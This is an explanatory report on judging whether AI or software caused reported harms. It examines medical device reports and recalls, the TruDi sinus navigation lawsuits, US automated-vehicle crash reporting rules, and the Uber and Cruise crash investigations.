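In the 2023 analysis, 10 of the 18 use problems harmed somebody (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Excluding the mammography machine barely changes this result. Of its 184 reports, 26 described harm, and at least one of those, a case of wrongly entered data, looks like a use problem. If that was the machine's only use problem, the ratio without the machine is about 4.3.

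But the reporting rules alone could produce such a ratio. They require reports of some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but a user's harmless mistake is usually not a malfunction, so nobody has to report it. MAUDE will then contain many harmless malfunctions and few harmless mistakes, which will make mistakes look more dangerous than malfunctions even if they aren't.

The 43 harmful events varied widely in severity. Of these, 23 involved extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because a scan had to be repeated. Two reports described deaths. In one, an ultrasound scan missed a leaking heart valve after the user had replaced the manufacturer's settings. The other was an anonymous complaint that a program for dosing insulin lowered blood sugar too fast, which the reporter linked to a death. If that is true, the program's own dose calculations could have been at fault, but the report gave no details of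 the events and the manufacturer could not confirm them.

Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices from authorisation to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). They used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a device changed its *hazard* of recall, the rate at which devices still on the market were recalled. A hazard ratio of 2 means twice the rate.

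The largest ratio, 4.45, was for products that combine software with a physical device, compared with software alone (95% credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). In the raw counts, recalls were also more common among combined products, at 29 of 239 (12.1%), than among software-only products, at 14 of 664 (2.1%). This fits the objection and the "more than algorithms" view equally well, because hardware adds ways to fail but also fails in ways that people notice.

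Devices with a reported usage problem had a hazard ratio of 3.33, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.71. The interval just includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls", a stronger claim than their data support. Of the recalled devices, 12 had a recorded usage problem, 11 had a software problem and 10 had a wrong output, and a single device could have all three. The study did not establish that any of these problems led to the recall.

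Some of the association may come from the European safety notices in the data. Manufacturers issue these notices to announce corrective actions, so a device with one is more likely to have a recall too. Reports with too little information to identify the problem had a ratio of 3.09, almost as high as usage problems, although the interval also included 1. Nine of the 18 devices with such a report were recalled.

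### Reports that don't wait for an injury

Babic and colleagues propose adding periodic reports to the single-event ones. Every three months, a manufacturer would tell the FDA about significant updates to its training data and substantial changes in how or where people use the device. It would also report on performance, for which the FDA would recommend benchmarks after consulting industry.

These reports would cover two kinds of change. Let X be the data the device receives about a patient and Y the patient's true condition. In *covariate shift*, the mix of patients, P(X), changes, but the relation between measurements and disease, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a glucose device might be trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. In *concept drift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same measurements imply a different risk. Babic and colleagues suggest this could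 happen when a hospital takes a triage tool tested on general patients and uses it to manage the queue for intensive care.

They also want manufacturers to test *algorithmic stability*, meaning that similar patients should get similar results. If f(x) is the device's output for patient x, a stable device satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for any two patients x and x′, where L is a fixed number. A small difference between two patients can then produce only a small difference in output. Their example is a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it. It might call a harmless mole malignant on a pale patient and benign on a darker one, even if the patients were alike in every way that matters medically. An ordinary report on either patient would not reveal this, because the fault appears only when somebody compares the two.

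However, manufacturers may not have the necessary data. They know when they have retrained a model, but it is the hospital that knows whether its patients have changed and which of them turned out to be ill. Babic and colleagues accept that some shifts will happen without the manufacturer's knowledge. They would also like independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report, which would be hard to complete within the current 30-day limit.

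Periodic reports could still help with individual cases. Suppose a program detected 95% of pneumonias before an update, and a quarterly report shows that it now detects only 85%. It now misses 15 of every 100 patients with pneumonia, up from five. If the new version still misses everyone the old one missed, the update caused 10 of the 15 misses. If nothing else is known about one of those 15 patients, the chance that the old version would have caught the disease is two in three. Nobody could calculate that chance from a MAUDE report on that patient alone.

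## Did machine learning cause the injuries reported with a sinus surgery navigation system?

In October 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA then received far more reports of problems with TruDi than before, and two patients who had strokes after sinus operations sued, blaming the AI. According to most of the injury reports, TruDi showed the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. But TruDi's FDA clearance documents describe a magnetic method of locating instruments that was in use before Acclarent added machine learning and did not change afterwards.

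### How TruDi locates an instrument

Sinus surgeons work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Both patients who sued had a *sinuplasty*, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus.

The company's summary to the FDA for the version cleared in January 2020, hosted by Innolitics, describes how the system tracks an instrument. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. The surgical team uses a probe to match points on the patient's face to a CT or MR scan made before the operation. A tracker on the forehead compensates for head movements. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan.

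The icon can appear in the wrong place even without machine learning. Someone may have calibrated the sensor badly, matched the scan to the face poorly or let the forehead tracker slip. Even a system that is working properly is off by about a millimetre. In simulated operations, the average error was 0.63 mm for the first version, from 2018, and 1.1 mm for the 2020 version. It was 1.2 mm for version 3, which the FDA cleared in July 2023, according to the summary hosted by Innolitics. The specification allows 2 mm. Most of the increase came before machine learning was added, so these tests are not evidence that the AI made the tracking worse.

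### What the learned component does

Acclarent named two new programs, TruSeg and TruPath, in its launch announcement, carried in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*. It promised help with planning before surgery and "real-time feedback" during it. The company said on LinkedIn that the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Hand-written code can find a shortest path, so machine learning may be used only to identify the anatomy.

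The summary for version 3 lists the tracking technology as the "same" as in 2020 and does not mention machine learning. Its new features include a 3D view of the path to the target and manual editing of the *segmentation* (the outlines of anatomical structures on the scan). Both features concern the map the surgeon sees, while the magnetic tracking determines where the icon appears on it.

This makes it unlikely that the learned component calculated the tip's position, but doesn't rule it out. The summaries are short, and the company wrote them. The machine learning also went on sale between the two clearances, and neither summary describes the software as it was then.

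A surgeon can also misjudge where the tip is when the icon is correct but the outline of the anatomy is wrong. If TruSeg drew the outline of a sinus a few millimetres too wide, so that it included part of the carotid artery, the surgeon might think the tip was safely inside the sinus when it was touching the artery. A complaint that TruDi gave the wrong location could describe either this fault or a tracking error.

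### A ninefold rise in reports

According to the Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly the three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has received at least 100 since. These later, unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Reportedly, the fluid that surrounds the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull.

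Before: 8 reports / 3 years ≈ 2.7 a year

After: 100 reports / 4 years = 25 a year

Reports per year therefore rose roughly ninefold. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise that large, but the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

The rise in reports would not show that TruDi had become more dangerous if surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, or if they used it three times as often and were three times as likely to report a problem. Reuters does not give the number of operations, so nobody can work out the rate of problems per operation from its figures.

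Use of TruDi probably grew, because it was a new product in 2018. The 2020 clearance extended it from sinus procedures to surgery at the base of the skull, which may have added riskier operations. Customers may also have become more likely to report problems. In a September 2023 recall notice, Acclarent asked them to report any problems with the affected equipment. The Reuters investigation cannot have caused the rise in reports, because it was not published until February 2026.

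The reports did not become noticeably more serious. One in eight reports described an injury before the change, and about one in ten did afterwards. This pattern would be expected if use had simply grown, but there was only one injury before the change, which is too few for a strong comparison.

### Recalls for misplaced instruments

Acclarent and Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, have recalled TruDi equipment at least five times because it might show an instrument incorrectly. The first of these began in March 2019, more than two years before TruDi included machine learning. It covered three lots of suction instruments with calibration faults, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0826-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), a copy of the FDA's recall data.

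The next recall began in November 2021, a few weeks after the AI launch. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists 1,543 wrongly calibrated suction instruments, with damage to the carotid artery among the possible results. Anyone who looked only at the dates could easily blame the new AI for errors caused by these instruments. Two later recalls also involved hardware. RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) covers another 265 wrongly calibrated suction instruments, and RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) covers 1,198 adapters that could make the system less accurate when used with certain patient trackers.

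Only the September 2023 recall concerned software. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the reason was that the displayed position of the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, differed from its actual position under software version 2.3.1. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The recall covers 141 units, and the FDA lists it as open.

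The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" but doesn't specify the change, so the entry doesn't show whether it was the addition of AI. The error affected only one kind of instrument, the curette. If the learned component had outlined the anatomy wrongly, the outline would have been wrong with every instrument, so a mistake in how ordinary code handled the curette is more likely.

The recalls make it plausible that the system caused some of the reported injuries, but they do not explain the two strokes. The software recall involved a curette, not a balloon, and neither Reuters nor the court opinion in Ralph's case links the recalled suction instruments to either operation.

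### The two lawsuits

The surgeon Marc Dean operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, both times in Texas. According to their lawsuits, each woman had a carotid artery injury and then a stroke.

Before suing, Ralph asked a court to make Acclarent give evidence. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), the appeal court's opinion, lists the three explanations she wanted to investigate. The surgeon or the doctor monitoring her nervous system might have been negligent, or the device might have been defective, particularly in using AI to map the sinus and show the surgeon where he was.

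Ralph's lawyer told the trial court that the monitoring had apparently worked, and that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, the icon may have been in the wrong place, the outlines on the scan may have been wrong, or the surgeon may have made a mistake. The lawyer also cited complaints, made since the AI was added, that surgeons had ended up in the wrong part of the sinus. The trial court granted Ralph's request, but the appeal court overturned the order in June 2024 because she had not shown that its benefit outweighed the burden on Acclarent. The appeal court did not rule on the cause of the stroke.

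Ralph then sued in Dallas County, alleging that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. Fernihough, who sued in federal court, alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that Dean warned the company about unresolved issues. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order prevented its reporters from seeing the supporting material.

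One of the lawsuits claims that TruDi was "arguably safer" before software changes added AI. Even if that is true, it compares two versions of the whole product, so it doesn't show that the trained model was at fault. A programmer adding TruSeg could have accidentally broken the tracking code. The update would then be a but-for cause of a misplaced icon, even though the trained model worked correctly. The 80% goal is also hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent was measuring. If one in five anatomical outlines were wrong, that would be alarming, but it would not mean that one in five instrument positions were wrong.

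Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. The 2020 clearance summary lists Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer, which supports the claim about distribution. Integra told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI to the injuries. Integra's case is strong for the learned component but weaker for the whole system, because the companies themselves recalled equipment that could show instruments in the wrong place.

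Dean's evidence may be very important, but he is not a neutral witness. Ralph's petition raised the possibility that Dean was at fault, and Acclarent had paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that Dean could not comment because of patient privacy and the lawsuits.

Both suits were still under way in February 2026. That month a federal judge in Fort Worth urged both sides in a suit over AI-guided surgery, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026).

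### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| More operations | Number of TruDi operations each year |
| More reporting | Dates of the reports, to see whether they cluster after recalls or lawsuits |
| Faulty hardware or other software | Lot numbers and software versions, checked against the recalls |
| Surgeon error | Video of the operation and a record of what the screen showed |
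| Learned component | Whether the surgeon used TruSeg or TruPath, and whether their output was correct for that patient |

To test whether the AI software caused the rise in reports, it would be most useful to compare problems per operation at hospitals with and without it over the same years. Growth in use would then matter much less, as would any increase in reporting that affected both groups. Hospitals that bought the software might still differ in other ways, such as taking on harder cases.

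To find the cause of any one stroke, investigators would need to know where the instrument's tip was, where its icon appeared and how the software had outlined the artery. A misplaced icon would suggest a tracking error, while a correctly placed icon with a wrong outline would suggest an error in the learned component, which could have contributed to the stroke only if the surgeon had relied on the outline.

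The outline may be easier to check than the icon's position. If the hospital still has the patient's scan and the company still has the old software, somebody can run the scan through it again. The icon's position may be lost, because both operations took place before the FDA cleared version 3, and the company's version 3 summary lists storage of patient data as a new feature that version 2 did not support.

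### The same operations in two databases

The MAUDE reports of the two strokes are unconfirmed. In both cases, a patient reportedly had a stroke after an accidental injury to a major artery during an operation with TruDi. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event, so the 100 or more TruDi reports may describe fewer than 100 events.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a separate entry for each patient. The AIID's *Incident 1436* (2026) covers Ralph's operation and originally listed one report, the Reuters article. Its summary line reads, "Alleged: Acclarent developed an AI system deployed by Marc Dean, which harmed Erin Ralph." The entry also includes Acclarent and Integra's denial of a causal connection. Incident 1528 covers Fernihough's operation, and the description in the AIID's *Donna Fernihough* also includes both the allegation and the denial.

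The editors later expanded Ralph's entry. The expanded version, *Erin Ralph* in the AI Incident Database, lists Integra as a developer of the system, although Integra did not buy Acclarent until about two years after the operation.

Both entries name TruPath as an implicated system alongside TruDi. Reuters mentioned TruPath only as an example of TruDi's AI features and did not report that Dean used it in either operation. The editors present all of this as alleged, but a researcher who counts incidents by implicated system will find two for TruPath.

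## What do mandatory crash reports say about the driving software?

A medical device report is required when the device may have caused or contributed to a harm. Companies mostly don't have to make that judgement when they report automated vehicle crashes in the US. Under the Standing General Order, a company must report certain crashes if the automation was in use shortly beforehand, even if a drunk driver ran into the car while it waited at a red light. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which first issued the order in 2021, uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate.

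### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A *Level 2* system can control both at once, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct any mistakes. Both levels are forms of driver assistance.

An *automated driving system* (ADS) does all the driving in at least some conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs nobody on standby, but it works only within set limits, such as one city in good weather. These limits are its *operational design domain*. Most robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

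The level of automation affects what a crash can show about the software. When a Level 2 car steers into a barrier, the driver has usually failed to correct it. The software error and the driver's lapse are then both necessary for the crash, like the stray click and the failed review in the radiotherapy case.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires reports only from the manufacturers and operators that the agency names (106 in May 2026), not from car owners.

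| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| A death, or a trip to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

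The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. It must file an update if it receives important new information, but it does not have to look for it.

### The 30-second rule

The system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A driver could switch off the automation, steer by hand for 25 seconds and hit a parked van, and the report would still list the system as engaged. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts, so the automation may never have controlled the car.

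This test links the software to a crash by timing, so a crash can meet it even if the software did not cause it. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of a crash in Atlanta in October 2026. A Waymo robotaxi was finishing a left turn when it met a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street. The robotaxi stopped. The truck pulled up beside it and then turned right, and its trailer hit the stationary robotaxi. A passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries, so Waymo had to report the crash within five days. The trailer might have missed the robotaxi if it had stopped a little earlier, but nothing in Waymo's account suggests a fault in the software.

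Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, objected that "crash" covers many events that manufacturers cannot influence, such as those involving a stationary vehicle. NHTSA kept the definition, explaining in its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), that a broad, objective definition limits the need for companies to make subjective judgements about what to report. This seems like the right choice for a first report. If companies had to report only crashes that their software might have caused, they would be judging their own products within days of the crash, much as device manufacturers do.

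NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle isn't moving. Suppose an automated car's software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes hard on a fast road, and the car behind runs into it. The report could truthfully describe the automated car as "stopped", even though the software's mistake contributed to the crash.

NHTSA defends the 30-second window as an allowance for handing over control and for "mode confusion", in which a driver is wrong about whether the car is driving itself. A much shorter window could miss a crash in which the system disengaged and left an unprepared driver ten seconds to react. But any cut-off will miss some crashes, such as one in which the driver struggles for 40 seconds with a situation the software created.

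The order also leaves out near misses. If the software fails to detect a cyclist but the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect data on near misses and successful interventions, but the agency replied that this would increase the burden on companies.

### What the form asks about cause

Driving software handles *perception* (working out what is around the car), *prediction* (estimating what other road users will do next) and *planning* (choosing a path). Engineers may use machine learning for any of these tasks, or train one network to do all three. Some companies also have remote staff who can send the car guidance or take control of it.

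NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the 137 data fields used before the amendment, and none of them records which of these parts failed. The amendment then reduced the number of fields. Most of the 137 describe things like the weather, the road and where the vehicles touched. These are the ones that bear most directly on cause:

| Field | What it can show | Can the company ask to keep it confidential? |
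|---|---|---|
| System engaged | Whether Level 2 or an ADS was on in the last 30 seconds | No |
| Type of driver or operator | Whether a person in the car, a remote person or nobody was responsible for part of the driving | No |
| Movement and speed before the crash | Whether the vehicle was turning, changing lanes or stopped | No |
| Available data | Whether there is video, a police report or data from the vehicle | No |
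| Automation version | Which version was in use | Yes |
| Within its operational design domain | Whether the system was operating in conditions it was designed for | Yes |
| Narrative | Whatever the company writes about the crash | Yes |

The operator field shows whether a robotaxi had remote support, but not whether an error was the remote operator's or the software's. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) points to five interventions by remote operators in Tesla's latest crash data. If a remote operator took over and drove a robotaxi into a fence a few seconds later, the ADS would still count as engaged, and the reader would have to learn from the narrative who was driving.

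The software version matters because a company can quickly change how its cars drive by sending them an update. The older form had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions. The amended order mentions only one field, for the name of the automation version, which seems to replace all three. If so, readers may no longer be able to tell whether crashes began after a particular software update.

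Companies can ask to withhold only three kinds of information, but all three are among the most useful for finding a cause. NHTSA keeps properly claimed information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request. The non-profit Consumer Reports argued in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing whether it could publish more.

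### California's reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles separately requires companies that test automated vehicles in the state to report a collision within 10 days if it caused damage, injury or death. The requirement has no 30-second window like the federal one, and it also covers crashes in manual driving. The form asks whether the vehicle was in autonomous mode, but as with the federal form, readers have to look for the cause in the company's own description.

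The state's annual *disengagement* reports come closer to identifying a component. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode switches off because of a failure, or when the test driver takes over for safety. Waymo has given reasons such as a perception discrepancy or an incorrect prediction of another road user's behaviour. The reports also include the miles driven in autonomous mode, so readers can calculate disengagements per mile.

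Still, most disengagements harm nobody, and companies use their own categories. Companies also have some freedom to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, so a cautious company can look worse than a careless one. In 2025 the department proposed replacing these reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. Reports of hard braking would capture some of the near misses that the federal order leaves out, although braking hard is sometimes the right response.

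### What the 2025 amendment dropped

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to file an update within ten days. They had to report crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance if a vehicle needed towing, and every crash with an automated driving system (ADS) engaged, however minor. Several companies might have to report the same crash, and a company with no crashes had to file a monthly report saying so.

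NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the agency's reasons for changing the reporting requirements. To meet the one-day deadline, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most serious crashes. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. The agency estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

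Consumer Reports objected most to the loss of Level 2 crash reports triggered by a vehicle being towed. A manufacturer may no longer have to report a crash in which a driver-assistance system steers a car into a ditch, if no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) also criticises the amendment for doing nothing about companies that had "drastically underreported" crashes. NHTSA's general answer is that it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations.

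The amendment also makes it harder to compare years. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), companies no longer have to report crashes in which another vehicle hit their automated car if the damage is below $1,000 and there are no serious consequences. NHTSA wanted to filter out many crashes in which the automated vehicle was standing still. Suppose a fleet's cars hit something in 40 crashes and get hit in 60, and half of those 60 are too minor to report under the new rule. The share of reported crashes in which the automated car did the hitting would rise from 40% to 57% (40 of 70), though its driving had not changed.

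### How many crashes, and whose?

In May 2026 NHTSA estimated how many reports it would receive each year:

| | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Companies expected to report | 43 | 67 |
| Five-day reports | 3,704 | 2,810 |
| Monthly reports of less serious crashes | None required | 2,615 |
| Updates to earlier reports | 333 | 112 |

These are forecasts, but the agency said the Level 2 figure was consistent with the reports it had received under the new rules. ADS vehicles account for more initial reports than Level 2 systems, 5,425 against 3,704, even though Level 2 systems are in millions of cars. This is partly because companies must report minor ADS crashes. If the monthly reports are excluded, Level 2 systems account for more.

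Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive, so neither total is a crash rate. Crash counts for new services are especially hard to interpret without mileage. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched its Cybercab service. That count could be alarming or unremarkable, depending on how far the cars had driven and how many of the crashes were other drivers' fault.

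Even with mileage data, companies' crash rates would not be comparable, because some companies learn of a much larger share of their crashes than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately through *telematics*, a wireless data link. Other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the automation was on. ADS vehicles tend to record and send more data than Level 2 cars, most of which belong to private owners.

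Consumer Reports gives two examples involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed its data collection programmes to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to identify and report crashes if they are technically able to receive data from their vehicles. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that it already covers information from any source.

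The effect on a comparison can be large. Imagine two manufacturers:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 50 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 4 |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 200 |
| Share the company learns about | 95% | 20% |
| Reports | 95 | 40 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.95 | 0.8 |

Company B's cars crash four times as often per mile as Company A's, but Company B files fewer than half as many reports. Dividing reports by miles driven narrows the gap, though B still looks slightly safer.

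Comparing one manufacturer with itself over time avoids some of this, provided its crash detection has not changed. Motorhead counted 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which a Tesla had driver assistance engaged and air bags deployed, up from about 350 a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles and points to a shift towards city driving, which rose from 36% to 42% of miles in Tesla's safety reports. But city roads accounted for about 44% of the 950 crashes, close to their share of the miles. If both figures cover the same cars, the shift can explain only a little of the increase. More miles, worse software and less attentive drivers all remain possible causes.

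### The planned permanent rule

The current order runs until April 2028. In the May 2026 notice, NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged for now and asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reporting requirements, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation.

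NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but it missed its original November target and had still not published a proposal by May 2026. According to the law firm Honigman, the agency said its proposal would consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled. Outsiders could use those figures to calculate reported crashes per mile for each company, although the differences in crash detection would remain.

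Other rules could eventually produce more direct evidence about the software. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described work on federal requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The budget office, OMB, also lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on how to assess how well automated driving systems perform. NHTSA expects to identify driving skills it can check with objective, repeatable tests, so it could find some weaknesses without waiting for a crash.

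## How do investigators and courts find the cause of an automated-driving crash?

Companies often file a crash report before anyone has studied the car's recordings. Investigators can use those recordings to reconstruct a crash to a fraction of a second, including how the software classified each object and where it predicted the object would go. The public records are especially detailed for two crashes, Uber's in Arizona in 2018 and Cruise's in San Francisco in 2023.

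### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The log below condenses the one in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

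| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
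| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, it would normally predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. But whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its past positions. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as standing still. So although the woman kept walking towards the car's lane, the system repeatedly predicted her path without using her earlier positions.

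Uber's automated driving system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake, and avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than that. In such cases the system suppressed braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator. After that second, the crash was still unavoidable within the limit. The system was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

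The operator looked down towards her phone six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Which parts were learned?

In its description of the software, the NTSB doesn't say which parts Uber had trained on data. Engineers usually use a trained network to tell pedestrians from vehicles, so the unstable classification was probably an error by a learned component. The rules for discarding past positions and suppressing braking look hand-written.

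The classifier was probably a but-for cause of the crash. If it had kept classifying the woman as a pedestrian, the system might have predicted her path from her speed, although Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. The rule about past positions was probably a but-for cause too, because those positions showed her approaching the car's lane however the system classified her.

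The braking rules mattered more for the force of the impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the system had started braking without the one-second pause, the car would have hit her at a speed in the low 30s mph. That estimate includes Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, and still without the pause, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s.

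Investigators can also test a cause by running the recorded data through different software. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says Uber did this with a version from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This suggests that better software could have prevented the crash. But Uber had changed several things, including the path prediction and the braking rules, so the test doesn't show which change was enough. To find that out, Uber would have had to test one change at a time.

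Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, might also have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated the system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to prevent them from relying too much on the automation. The NTSB attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

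The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the classifier. The agency found that the system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, but it treated such errors as normal in an experimental system and faulted Uber for not guarding against them. That makes sense for an agency whose job is to prevent accidents, not assign blame. But anyone who copied only the probable cause into a database would record human error and omit the probable failure of a learned component.

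### Cruise's two collisions in one

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

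Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent decided it could not assign a single root cause to the incident, so it analysed the impact and the dragging separately.

An investigation of a Cruise robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian attributed the impact to a Nissan, with the robotaxi's failure to anticipate the danger as a contributing factor. Cruise used a deep learning model to predict where people and vehicles would go. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, the predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the driving system checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. The model's predictions therefore seem to have contained a useful warning that the planning software did not use. Cruise redacted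 much of the description of the planning software, so outsiders cannot tell whether that software was also learned.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) discusses an earlier prediction. While the pedestrian was still in the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but if the car had waited, it would have been further back when the Nissan threw her into its lane. The correct prediction may therefore have been a but-for cause of the second impact, much as a correct "normal sinus rhythm" reading can delay treatment for a heart attack. Koopman objects to the car accelerating at all, because California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

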